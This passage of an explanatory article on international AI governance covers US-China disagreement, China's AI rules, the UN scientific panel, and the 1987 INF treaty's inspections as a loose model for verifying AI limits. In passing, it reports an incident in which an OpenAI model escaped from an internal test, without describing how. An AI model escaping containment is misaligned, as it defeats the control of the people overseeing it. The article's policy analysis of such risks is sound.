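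Trump and Xi disagreed openly about civilian AI at the same meeting. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, and Xi said AI must remain under human control. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### China's own rules and the United Nations

Chinese law partly backs up Xi's words. Since August 2023, binding rules have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. But these rules largely cover the content chatbots produce, and they exempt models that a company hasn't offered to the public. They would not cover a Chinese model that escaped from an internal test, as OpenAI's did, though China's general cybersecurity laws would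 still apply.

In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee published a framework that makes preventing loss of control over AI one of its principles, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

China's government can stop a company. In November 2020, it halted the financial company Ant Group's record share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The US government has less power to stop any frontier AI developer. It is much harder to tell whether China's government would use its power for safety when it also wants its companies to catch up with American ones, because China has no independent courts or press to hold it to its own rules.

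The United Nations cannot make binding rules on AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created both the scientific panel that studied the OpenAI incident and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but the panel can only assess evidence and the dialogue can only discuss it. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation. The panel may still be useful, because governments that don't trust each other's experts need a shared account of what happened before they can negotiate about it.

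### What the 1987 missile treaty had

The missile treaty that Anthropic has suggested as a loose model for AI, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. They exchanged lists of where the missiles were, checked the lists in person, and watched the missiles being destroyed. Each side could also make surprise visits to the other's sites for 13 years: 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five, or

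3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185

in all.

The most relevant part for AI is the inspection of Votkinsk, a missile factory in Russia. It had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The first stages of the two looked alike from outside. American inspectors lived beside the factory, measured what came out of the gate, and could X-ray large containers and open a few each year. So the two countries found a way to tell a permitted object from a very similar banned one without letting inspectors roam the factory.

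The analogy to missile treaties fails in several ways. Inspectors can watch the gate a missile has to leave through, but someone can copy a model's weights over a network, and inspectors can't yet reliably check what a chip is doing. The two governments also owned their missiles and could order soldiers to destroy them. Frontier models belong to companies, so the US government would need a law giving it power over them before it could keep a promise to China.

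Both countries also kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so giving up one class was a relatively small sacrifice. A limit on frontier AI would restrict a technology that both governments expect to determine which country is richer and stronger.

Negotiations on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took six years, from November 1981 to December 1987, including a break of more than a year. At its recent pace, Anthropic could release about 14 models in that time. A missile that inspectors learned to recognize in 1988 had not changed by 1998, whereas an AI treaty would need new limits almost as soon as it took effect. Inspections under the missile treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile and left the treaty in 2019.

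The treaty is still encouraging in that two governments that deeply distrusted each other let foreign inspectors live next to their weapons factories. Few people would have predicted this in 1981.

### What would show that governments can do this

The best evidence that governments can act in time would be an agency changing a limit or a test between one frontier model and the next without needing new legislation. A law that passed quickly but didn't apply for another three years would be weaker evidence. Once an agency had the power to stop a model, the public could count the days between the first warning about a model and the order to stop it.

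A regulator will show independence if it imposes a requirement that the largest developers have publicly opposed and keeps it after they lobby against it. Researchers could also compare each draft of a bill with the companies' proposals, and count how many evaluators and officials later take jobs at the companies they checked. To test Sacks's claim, they could check whether the number of startups training their own models falls after a law takes effect, compared with places without such a law.

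An unannounced drill of the US-China channel would be an easy first test of cooperation. Each side could send a mock alert and record how long the other took to find someone who understood it. A real warning would be much better evidence, particularly if it described an incident that the government receiving it hadn't detected. The hardest test would be for each country to let the other's inspectors check a data center where a company was training a frontier model. Neither has offered to, and the US government doesn't yet have the legal power to make an American company admit inspectors.
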